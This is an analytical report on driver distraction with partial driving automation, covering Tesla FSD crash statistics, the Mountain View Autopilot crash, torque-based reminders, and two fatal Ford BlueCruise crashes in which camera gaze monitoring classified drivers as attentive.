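IIHS's 2026 study shows that police reports reveal little about secondary tasks. The researchers used data from safe-driving apps, which detect crashes and record when a driver handles the phone, makes a call or has the screen unlocked. They linked nearly 17,000 crashes in these data to police reports from four states for 2021 to 2024, matching records that were within 15 minutes and one mile of each other.

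The apps recorded phone use in the last 30 seconds before 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes and 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes. Police recorded it in less than 1 percent of each. IIHS cautiously concludes that police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least 7. Its published counts give a factor of about 7 for single-vehicle crashes when only the last 10 seconds are included. When the last 30 seconds are included, the factor is about 12 for single-vehicle crashes and 32 for two-vehicle crashes. Police and the apps recorded the same activity in only three crashes.

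Much of this phone use was passive, and a driver with a map open on an unlocked screen may not have been looking at it. But the police reports undercount phone use nearly as severely when passive use is excluded. In two-vehicle crashes, the apps recorded drivers tapping, swiping or otherwise handling the phone 590 times, compared with 17 times in the police reports.

The study shows that researchers cannot use police reports to count how many Level 2 crashes involved a phone. Drivers who can blame the automation may be even less likely than other drivers to mention one. The study does not show that the phones caused the crashes. If drivers had their screens unlocked for 8 percent of all driving, finding screens unlocked before 8 percent of crashes would suggest no added risk.

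### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla publishes the most favorable safety figures for a Level 2 system. They cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and controls speed like other Level 2 systems but also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Tesla generally counts a collision as major when an airbag or a similar restraint deploys.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
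|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.1–5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with features such as automatic emergency braking | 2.1 million |
| Older Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| Tesla's estimate for all US vehicles | 699,000 |

The figure for older Teslas comes from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), and the others come from Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Tesla often claims that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions than the baseline in the last row.

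That baseline counts a different kind of crash. Tesla says it divided all US vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A car can need towing without its airbags deploying, and the count seems to include vehicles that were driven away. Reuters (2026) had a former NHTSA statistician, Marco Benedetti, recalculate an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes. When he counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the figure fell to about three. The average Tesla is also 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, so it is more likely to have effective crash avoidance features.

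Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes the mismatch in crash types and still leaves FSD with an advantage of 2.4 to 2.7 times. Part of this advantage comes from FSD being used more on highways. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, 63 percent of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46 percent of manual miles. If crashes are three times as frequent per mile off the highway, as in Tesla's own US estimate, this difference alone would make FSD's crash rate about 17 percent lower than that of manual driving. For Autopilot, which drivers used mainly on highways, Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving, and Cicchino reports that the adjusted crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had claimed.

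Road type cannot explain the whole difference for FSD, because Tesla also compares driving on the same class of road. Major collisions were 69 percent less frequent with FSD on arterial roads, 50 percent on urban collector roads and 40 percent on local roads. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results do not establish cause. All the FSD cars also had Tesla's newer hardware, while the manual group included older cars. To produce a 50 percent reduction by themselves, these differences would have to make manual miles twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road. That would be a large difference, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to rule it out.

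In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2025) points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the driver with the more dangerous miles. He also objects that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last 5 seconds, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver takes over after FSD makes a mistake and crashes 10 seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. He adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, though this matters less when comparing Teslas with each other, because it affects manual driving too.

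More data will not remove these problems. EVWire (2026) reports that Teslas using FSD on highways in five European countries had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometers, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had about nine. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers may have chosen easier conditions for FSD.

### How much harm could go unnoticed

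Fleet studies could easily miss the harm that secondary tasks cause. With both systems on, the Virginia owners spent 10.7 percent of the time looking at something unrelated to driving, compared with 4.4 percent in manual driving. If crash risk doubles during such glances in either mode, the additional glances would raise the crash rate by about 6 percent while the automation is on. If drivers use the automation for 15 percent of their highway miles, their total highway crash rate would rise by only about 1 percent.

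Even if looking away multiplied the risk by ten, the total would rise by only about 6 percent, well within the confidence interval for the BMWs in Cicchino's study. The lack of a visible increase in crashes is therefore weak evidence that the distraction is harmless. The automation could also prevent enough crashes to offset the harm, or add to the harm through failures that attentive drivers miss.

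Nobody has shown convincingly that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that crash avoidance features already prevent. There is no reliable estimate of how many crashes secondary tasks cause among drivers using it. To make one, researchers would need to know where drivers were looking and whether the automation was on, both before crashes and during ordinary driving on similar roads. Tesla's newer cars have a cabin camera and record when FSD is on, so the company may be able to supply much of this information, but Reuters reports that it keeps its underlying crash data secret.

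## Tesla Autopilot: reminders to hold the wheel and what drivers learned from them

Police reports rarely show what a driver was doing before a crash, but phone logs and vehicle data sometimes do. In March 2018, a man died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla steered itself out of its lane, probably while he was playing a game on his phone. Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, checked his attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. The crash investigation and a later trial with new Tesla drivers show what this check can detect and what drivers learn from it.

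### A hand on the wheel as a sign of attention

A driver who holds the steering wheel turns it very slightly, even without meaning to. A sensor can measure this turning force, which engineers call torque. If Autopilot measured no torque for some time, it began a series of warnings, which the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes as they worked in 2018:

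1. A white light flashes on the instrument panel, with a message asking the driver to apply light force to the wheel.
2. After 15 more seconds, the car sounds a warning.
3. After 10 more seconds, it sounds another.
4. After 5 more seconds, it chimes continuously, turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane.

Three audible warnings within an hour also disabled the automatic steering until the driver had turned the car off and on again.

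The delay before the flashing light depended on speed, road type and traffic. It was 3 minutes on a divided highway when the car was traveling above 45 mph behind another vehicle. At 65 mph, a car covers more than 3 miles in that time, and it would continue for another half a minute before starting to slow down.

The check is based on the assumption that someone with a hand on the wheel is probably driving. Holding the wheel also has some direct benefit, since it helped drivers in Hussain and colleagues' experiment correct a drifting car sooner.

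Torque can be a misleading measure of attention, however. A driver can pass the check by resting one hand on the wheel while typing with the other, but will fail it if he watches the road closely with both hands in his lap. Tesla told the NTSB that a light touch does not always register, so some drivers fail even with a hand on the wheel. The system also accepted a few other actions as signs of engagement, such as using the turn signal, but a driver can do these without looking at the road.

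### The Mountain View crash

The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work in a Model X. Autopilot had been on continuously for 19 minutes. He had set it to 75 mph, but it was following another car at about 65. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left, leaving a widening triangle of pavement between the two roads, with a concrete barrier at its far end.

| Time before impact | What happened |
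|---|---|
| 5.9 s | The car steers left toward the triangle. The sensor measures no torque from the driver. |
| 3.9 s | The car is inside the triangle, no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and begins to speed up from 62 mph. |
| 0 s | The car hits the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed its crash avoidance systems to detect a crash cushion. The driver did not brake or steer. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

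Logs from the driver's work phone showed that a strategy game was the frontmost application when he crashed. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone transferred an average of 204 kilobytes of data per minute, about as much as online play uses. The game had also been active while he commuted with Autopilot on during each of the previous four days. The logs do not show whether he was holding the phone, so the NTSB says only that the game "likely" distracted him. The evidence for distraction is still strong, because he did nothing for almost 6 seconds as the car left its lane in daylight.

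Autopilot had warned him twice with the flashing light earlier in the trip, and one of those times it had gone on to sound an alert. In the last 15 minutes it gave no warning, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. During the final minute, the sensor measured no torque for 43 percent of the time, or about 26 seconds. It registered a hand on the wheel for the other 34 seconds, although he was probably playing for at least part of that time.

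The NTSB attributed the crash to the limits of Autopilot's steering and to the driver's distraction and overreliance. It said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed, and called torque "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". It asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to require systems that meet them in new Level 2 cars. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to sense drivers' engagement more effectively. By 2020, only Tesla had not officially replied.

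### A failure the driver knew about

The driver had seen Autopilot make the same mistake before. Vehicle data show that it had steered left on February 27 and March 19, apparently near the same spot. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within 2 seconds. After the second time, four days before his death, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost taken him into the median again.

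DeGuzman's trained drivers took over sooner at failures they could predict, but the Mountain View crash shows that knowing where the automation tends to fail does not always protect a driver. Investigators found the wrong turn on only two of the 15 days of data they reviewed, so the car had probably passed the exit correctly on most mornings. A driver absorbed in a game may also not notice the exit approaching.

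The earlier incidents also show why a rule about holding the wheel makes some sense. The driver may have reacted quickly because he was holding the wheel, or he may have been holding it because he was already paying attention. Two incidents are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Could a faster reminder have helped?

In June 2018, Tesla shortened the delays. With no torque on the wheel, the flashing light appeared after 60 seconds at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. Tesla also made the warning appear sooner if the car lost track of the lane lines while the driver's hands were off the wheel. European rules for lane-keeping systems already required a visual warning within 15 seconds and a sound after 30, and Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its cars in Europe to comply.

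A 10-second or 15-second timer would probably not have gone off during the final approach at Mountain View, because the sensor registered the driver's hand until about 6 seconds before impact. The change concerning lane lines is more relevant, because Autopilot briefly lost its prediction of the lane as it steered left, and the old software gave no warning when this happened.

Whether a camera would have helped depends on when he looked down. Suppose it had warned him after 5 seconds of looking away, as Ford's BlueCruise does. If he had already been looking at the phone for 5 seconds when the car began to steer left, he would have had almost 6 seconds to respond. If he looked down only when the car began to steer, the warning would have come less than a second before impact.

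NHTSA's defect investigators found that most crash situations leave the driver less than 3 seconds to notice the danger and react. A reminder with a 10-second delay can rarely come in time. It has to work mainly by getting drivers to watch the road during the rest of the trip, so that they are already looking when something goes wrong. There is some evidence that faster prompts can do this. In a NHTSA study that the NTSB cites, drivers were more attentive when prompted after 2 seconds of disengagement than after 7.

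### Fourteen newcomers and 3,858 warnings

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) from IIHS and MIT examined how reminders affect drivers over time. They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot still monitored drivers only by the torque on the steering wheel. The researchers analyzed what the drivers did before, during and just after each warning.

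The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, according to IIHS. That is about one warning every 3 miles, or every 3 minutes at 60 mph. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

Drivers responded to the warnings in about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Just under 2 percent of the warnings (72) escalated to more urgent ones. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, in which the car slows to a stop and the driver cannot use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver caused 12 of the lockouts, and three drivers caused the other 4.

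Initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent from the first week to the fourth, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. If both rates are per mile, the share of initial reminders that escalated fell by about 71 percent (1 − 0.36 / 1.26). After the first week, drivers also ended initial reminders about half a second sooner.

The escalation figures are based on few events. Seventy-two escalations in a month is about 18 a week, and the driver with 12 lockouts accounts for at least a sixth of them. If that driver had most of those lockouts early and then learned to avoid them, the group's rate would fall sharply even if nobody else changed.

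### Compliance or the minimum response

On a favorable interpretation, the drivers learned to follow the rules. The car prompted them to put force on the wheel, and they did so sooner and let fewer warnings escalate. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, says the results show that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The increase in initial reminders may be harmless, since a driver who relaxes her grip while watching the road will trigger more of them. Faster roads may also explain some of the increase. If the delay before a reminder was shorter at higher speeds, as in the 2018 software, a driver who used Autopilot on faster roads in the fourth week would get more reminders without holding the wheel any less.

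The less favorable interpretation is that drivers learned they could leave the wheel alone until the reminder appeared, nudge it, and go back to what they were doing. IIHS president David Harkey takes this view, comparing the reminders to training that teaches people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel".

The drivers' behavior around the warnings favors Harkey's view. During the warnings and in the 10 seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly did secondary tasks, looked away from the road and had both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner and sooner after a warning ended. A looser grip or a faster road cannot easily explain why they looked away more. If the reminders had made drivers more attentive, these changes should have been in the opposite direction.

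But these observations cover only the time around the warnings. Drivers may have held the wheel and watched the road during the rest of the trip. The researchers could test this by comparing the share of all Autopilot driving time that drivers spent looking away from the road in the first and fourth weeks. IIHS also doesn't compare Autopilot driving with manual driving. Two of the three Volvo groups became busier with secondary tasks over the month even when they drove manually, and the Tesla drivers may have done the same.

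The reminders could still make driving safer by interrupting long lapses in attention. According to IIHS, crash risk rises the longer a driver's attention wanders, but frequent short lapses may leave too little attention in between. The reminders also help only if the driver looks up at the road. IIHS describes the first reminder as an icon and a message on the central display with a flashing blue light. A driver can notice the flash and nudge the wheel without looking at the road.

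Some of the Utah commuters silenced warnings in the same way. None of these drivers had to be reckless or technically skilled to learn what stopped the warning, because they had seen the same action stop it hundreds of times. Drivers might learn a better habit from a system that rewards looking at the road, provided that it can measure where they are looking.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using the system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering almost every model it had sold in the United States with automatic steering. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

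Tesla fixed the cars with a software update, sent over a wireless connection. Depending on the car's hardware, the update was to include:

- more prominent visual alerts;
- simpler ways to turn the automatic steering on and off;
- extra checks when the driver turns it on, when the car is off controlled-access highways, and when it approaches traffic lights or signs;
- suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to stay responsible for the driving.

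Suspending access to the system is the part most likely to change habits, because drivers who want to keep using it have a reason to avoid suspension. But the trial suggests that drivers threatened with suspension will learn to do whatever the sensor detects, which means applying torque to the wheel if it measures torque.

Tesla said in its filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall to resolve the investigation. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, calls the recall voluntary and says the new alerts will encourage drivers to meet their "continuous supervisory responsibility". On this view, the driver operates the car, and the update helps him supervise it as he had already agreed to do.

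NHTSA soon doubted that the update had worked, and in April 2024 it opened a new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). In the original investigation, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It now cited 20 crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

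The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. Even an update that halved the number of crashes would leave some, and NHTSA gave no crash rates for the months before and after it. The tests are more direct evidence. In a letter to Tesla, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency said it was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update. This comparison applies to cars whose cabin camera could not see the driver, so it suggests that Tesla had not made the warnings start sooner when the car relied only on steering-wheel torque. It does not show whether the update improved monitoring when the camera had a clear view.

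NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, as having received the update as of January 2026. That figure shows only that the software was installed. The inquiry into whether the update works still appears to be open more than two years after it began.

### Cameras and Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla has since added its cabin camera to the monitoring. Cars.com reports in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* that, according to Tesla, the camera detects inattentive drivers and the car sounds an alert to bring their eyes back to the road. This addresses the main weakness of monitoring steering-wheel torque, since a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone could now get a warning.

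Monitoring matters at least as much with FSD as with Autopilot, because FSD also handles city streets. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 45 mph and would normally begin to brake gently, at 3 meters per second squared. If it fails to brake, the driver has about 2 seconds before only hard braking will stop it at the line, and a single look at a message can take that long.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into Teslas that ran red lights or drove in the wrong direction with FSD on, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The agency initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. It plans to examine whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond. If they had neither, even perfect driver monitoring would not have prevented the crashes.

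Camera monitoring has not stopped some drivers from ignoring the road altogether. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos that owners have posted of themselves sleeping, playing video games, watching television and working on laptops while FSD drives. Some boast that they have beaten the monitoring. NBC News found dozens of videos in which drivers of moving Teslas appeared to be asleep, including 17 posted in 2026, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha.

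These videos are good evidence that drivers can defeat or outlast the monitoring, but not of how often they do. People choose what to post, and some may pretend to sleep to attract viewers. On the other hand, a driver who falls asleep by accident is unlikely to film it. Seventeen videos are very few for the billions of miles that Teslas have driven with FSD, but they can't show whether the behavior is common or rare. Measuring the rate would require camera data from a random sample of trips.

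The NBC News report led Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress, to write to the Secretary of Transportation, calling for the safety regulator to act. Soha reports that he argued that Tesla's monitoring does not reliably keep drivers attentive and that some owners have found simple ways around it. He also criticized a message that some Teslas show when they detect drowsiness. It tells the driver to stay focused while using FSD, and he fears that tired drivers will read it as a suggestion to turn FSD on.

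Whether such a message does harm depends on what the driver would otherwise do. Someone determined to drive home tired may well be safer if the car can hold its lane and brake, but someone who would have pulled over for a nap is probably less safe. A message telling drivers to stop and rest would avoid this problem, though some would ignore it.

### How much responsibility the driver can carry

Tesla's written instructions are clear. In 2018, drivers could enable automatic steering only after confirming that they would pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel, and the owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla now says FSD requires a driver who monitors the road and that none of its features can replace an attentive driver. No carmaker can stop every driver who is determined to misuse the system, and Tesla can reasonably say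 that a driver who goes to sleep at the wheel has broken a rule he knew.

Tesla can also argue that the automation makes up for some inattention. Its crash figures are favorable to FSD, though the comparison with manual driving has serious weaknesses. If FSD does reduce crashes, stricter reminders could lead to more deaths by annoying drivers into switching it off.

The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at watching a machine that almost never fails, and argues that carmakers should design for misuse they can foresee rather than rely on instructions. The trial with newcomers supports this argument, because ordinary volunteers drifted toward the minimum response within a month even though they knew researchers were recording them. The Mountain View driver had received the warnings, and his wife recalled that he had been told to keep his hands on the wheel.

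Tesla's advertising also weakens its instructions. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to visit her family, and Elon Musk has said the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Lawyers who spoke to Osmonbekov object that people who need help because of slow reactions or poor eyesight are often the least able to supervise the car. Younger drivers face a similar mismatch if they buy a system because it promises to relieve them of driving and then have to watch it constantly.

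Courts and regulators have not placed all of the responsibility on the driver. In 2025, a Miami jury found Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. In March 2026, according to Soha, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of FSD in 3.2 million cars to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation covers nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In sun glare or fog, the road-facing cameras may miss a hazard, so the driver needs to be watching the road before the car can warn of it.

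## Ford BlueCruise: two fatal crashes under camera monitoring

Ford's BlueCruise checks the driver's attention with a camera instead of a torque sensor. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es with hands-free BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. For the last 5 seconds before each crash, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive.

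### How the camera classifies gaze

The camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to estimate which of several zones the driver is looking at. According to the NTSB, these zones include the windshield, the center screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells. The software treats the driver as looking at the road only when the estimated zone is the windshield.

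When the driver's gaze leaves the windshield, a timer starts. After 5 seconds, the car begins a series of alerts:

1. A warning appears on the instrument panel, with a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
2. If the driver still does not look at the road, the sound becomes continuous, and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

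The timer resets to zero as soon as the system detects the driver's eyes on the windshield, and a single reading of 0.2 seconds is usually enough. A driver could therefore alternate between looking at the center screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds for an hour without getting an alert, even though his eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time.

The camera system detects only distraction. Ford has a separate feature for drowsiness, but it estimates alertness from variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. Neither feature can detect that a driver using BlueCruise is drunk or drowsy.

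### San Antonio: the last half minute

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. He was traveling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. The road was straight and well lit, with little traffic, and a driver could see the Honda's position from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A woman driving ahead of him changed lanes in time. He hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and its driver died.

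The Ford sounded a chime 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact because the driver was looking away from the road. Each time, he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. The camera's recording covers only the last 5 seconds before impact, during which he looked at the center screen for a total of 4 seconds.

The NTSB adds these figures and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the look that set off the first alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it falls outside that period. The data establish only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away in the last 30. The real total may well be higher, because the published data do not show where he was looking for most of the time between the alerts.

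The second alert came early enough for the driver to prevent the crash. The Honda was then about 880 feet ahead, and a car braking hard from 75 mph needs a little over 200 feet to stop, which left him about 6 seconds to recognize the danger and start braking. The alert ends only when the system detects the driver's eyes on the road, so he almost certainly looked up, but within a few seconds he was looking at the screen again.

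### How short looks reset the timer

The next table shows where he looked during the last 5 seconds. It compares Ford's timer, which triggers an alert at 5 seconds, with the AttenD buffer, which drains and refills as in the earlier example with two drivers. The buffer starts full, at 2 seconds.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Ford's timer at the end | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
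| 5.0–3.6 s | Center screen | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 0 | 0.9 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Center screen | 1.6 s | 0 (empty from 2.3 s before impact) |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0 | 0.3 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Center screen | 1.0 s | 0 (empty from 0.9 s before impact) |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0 | 0.1 s |

Ford's timer never gets near 5 seconds because it resets each time the driver looks briefly at the road. None of the recorded looks at the screen exceeds the 2-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines either, although the first may have begun before the recording. The buffer, however, runs out twice. The danger came from how little time the driver spent watching the road between looks at the screen.

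A warning 2.3 seconds before impact would still have come too late to prevent the crash. The NTSB cites Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving, in which people took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after glancing into the car for less than 1.1 seconds. They took 2 seconds to respond when the glance lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. If the man had braked 1.5 seconds after the warning, he would have hit the Honda at about 57 mph.

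But the buffer may not have been full at the start. To refill it after the second alert, the driver would have had to watch the road for about 2 of the next 3 seconds. If it had held only 1 second, the warning would have come 4 seconds before impact, and he could have stopped by braking within 2 seconds. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, uses a different kind of running total, which resets only after a 2-second look at the road. None of his three recorded looks would have reset it.

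It is also hard to notice a stopped car in a 0.4-second look. On an empty road at night, a driver can tell that a car has stopped mainly by seeing it grow larger. During the driver's first recorded look at the road, the Honda grew in his view by only about 12 percent. During the second, it grew by a third, but by then he was less than 180 feet away and could no longer have stopped in time.

Expectation also affects whether people notice hazards. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, people could recognize a hazard from less than half a second of road video when half of the clips contained one. In another, only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57 percent of the hazards. A driver on a nearly empty highway has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

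### Philadelphia: looking at the windshield, but perhaps not through it

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing on the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car when a 23-year-old woman, with BlueCruise steering her Ford, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. Both men died.

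BlueCruise alerted the driver 26 seconds before impact for looking away from the road, and 3 seconds later it registered her eyes on the road again. For the last 5 seconds, it classified every reading of her gaze as "front windshield". But a picture the camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her with her forearms on the steering wheel, holding a dark rectangular object just above it. The NTSB concludes that the object was probably a phone.

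The likely explanation for the gaze readings is that the system estimates the direction of a driver's gaze but not the distance to what the driver is looking at. A line from her eyes to a phone on top of the wheel would reach the windshield if extended. The camera faces the driver from below the top of the wheel, so it does not capture the part of the phone that blocks the road.

Investigators tested this in November 2024 in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility. They adjusted the seat and steering wheel until the live camera picture matched the one from the crash. A driver then looked at a series of targets, and the investigators noted which zone the system reported for each.

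| Target | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by the phone | Hidden by the phone |
| The phone | – | Windshield | Windshield |
| Lower windshield, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Instruments | Switched between the two |

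They placed the markers at least 2.6 inches from the lower edge of the windshield zone to allow for the camera's maximum tracking error of 4.1 degrees. The system correctly classified nearly all looks at the markers, so a badly aimed camera does not explain the result for the phone. It also recognized a look at the top of the wheel as inside the car. The problem arose when the phone was high enough to line up with the windshield.

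The test used one driver, who was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash, in a stationary car. It shows that someone holding a phone in this position could read it without getting an alert, but not that she was reading one. Her phone records show a 5-second call about 9 minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time. App use would not appear in those records, and investigators never obtained data from the phone itself.

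### Alcohol, speed and automatic braking

Distraction was only one of several causes, and the two crashes differ in how well the evidence separates them.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Ford driver showed no signs of intoxication; Honda driver probably above 0.3 g/dL | Ford driver at an estimated 0.14–0.19 g/dL |
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
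| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 s | About 5 s |
| Automatic emergency braking | Switched on, did not brake | Switched on, did not brake |
| Evidence of distraction | Recorded looks at the screen, two alerts | Picture of a likely phone, one alert |

In both states, the law presumes that a driver with 0.08 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood is impaired. A hospital measured 0.126 in the Philadelphia driver's blood serum about 3.5 hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood does, so the NTSB divided the result by 1.2. It then added what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour:

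0.126 / 1.2 + 3.5 × (0.01 to 0.025) = 0.14 to 0.19

She also had traces of cannabis in her blood, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so they are weak evidence of her condition while driving.

Driving at 72 mph rather than 45 mph cut the time she had to react by more than half. The road curved over a slight crest, so a driver could see the Elantra from about 524 feet away. A car needs roughly 200 feet to stop from 72 mph, which leaves about 3 seconds to notice the Elantra and start braking. At 45 mph, it needs less than 80 feet, which leaves almost 7 seconds.

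She may have had less time than that, because a Hyundai Genesis was ahead of her in the same lane. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's sensors last detected the Genesis 1.8 seconds before impact, when it was already in the next lane, but they didn't record when it had stopped blocking her view. The NTSB's view that an attentive driver at the speed limit could probably have reacted in time is well supported, but it is less clear that one at 72 mph could have stopped.

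Ford has an optional feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so it would have allowed up to 65 mph in the work zone. Her car was going faster, which suggests that the feature was off.

Automatic emergency braking could not make up for either driver's inattention. It acts only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the combined system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level of confidence. The camera alone never identified a threat. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for a person to respond.

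Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. It also defended its caution about false alarms as consistent with the rest of the industry. The 65 mph limit in its adaptive cruise control comes from the same caution. Ford's explanation reasonably accounts for why the brakes did not act, but it makes the driver's attention more important, because Ford knew that the backup was weakest in the conditions of these crashes.

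Starting in September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to brake automatically and avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the car must brake but need not slow by any set amount. According to the NTSB, a car that started braking 146 feet from the Honda at 74 mph would have hit it at about 39 mph. In past rear-end crashes, that drop in speed lowered the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

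### How well the crashes support overreliance

In a news release, the NTSB (2026) announced that it had found overreliance in both crashes, based on a definition that includes using an automated system without properly monitoring it. By that definition, almost any distracted BlueCruise driver is overrelying on the system. It is harder to determine whether these drivers looked away because they trusted it.

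The San Antonio evidence for this is fairly strong. The man had bought the car new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. He showed in conversation with Ford that he understood the system. He twice looked away for at least 5 seconds at about 75 mph, which few people would risk while steering themselves, and he looked away again after each alert. The recorded looks of 1 to 1.6 seconds are much weaker evidence, because drivers often look at a navigation screen for that long when driving manually.

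Some doubt remains because investigators could not interview the driver, and nobody recorded how he used the screen when he drove manually. He told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road" but might have glanced at the screen. He may have believed this, since he did keep looking up. If so, he misjudged how much he could take in with such short looks, and perhaps also how much the car could do.

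The case is weaker in Philadelphia. Investigators don't know how much experience the woman had with BlueCruise, and alcohol alone could explain why she failed to react to something straight ahead of her. Some sober drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment hit an obstacle while looking at it, so her failure to react doesn't prove that she was reading her phone.

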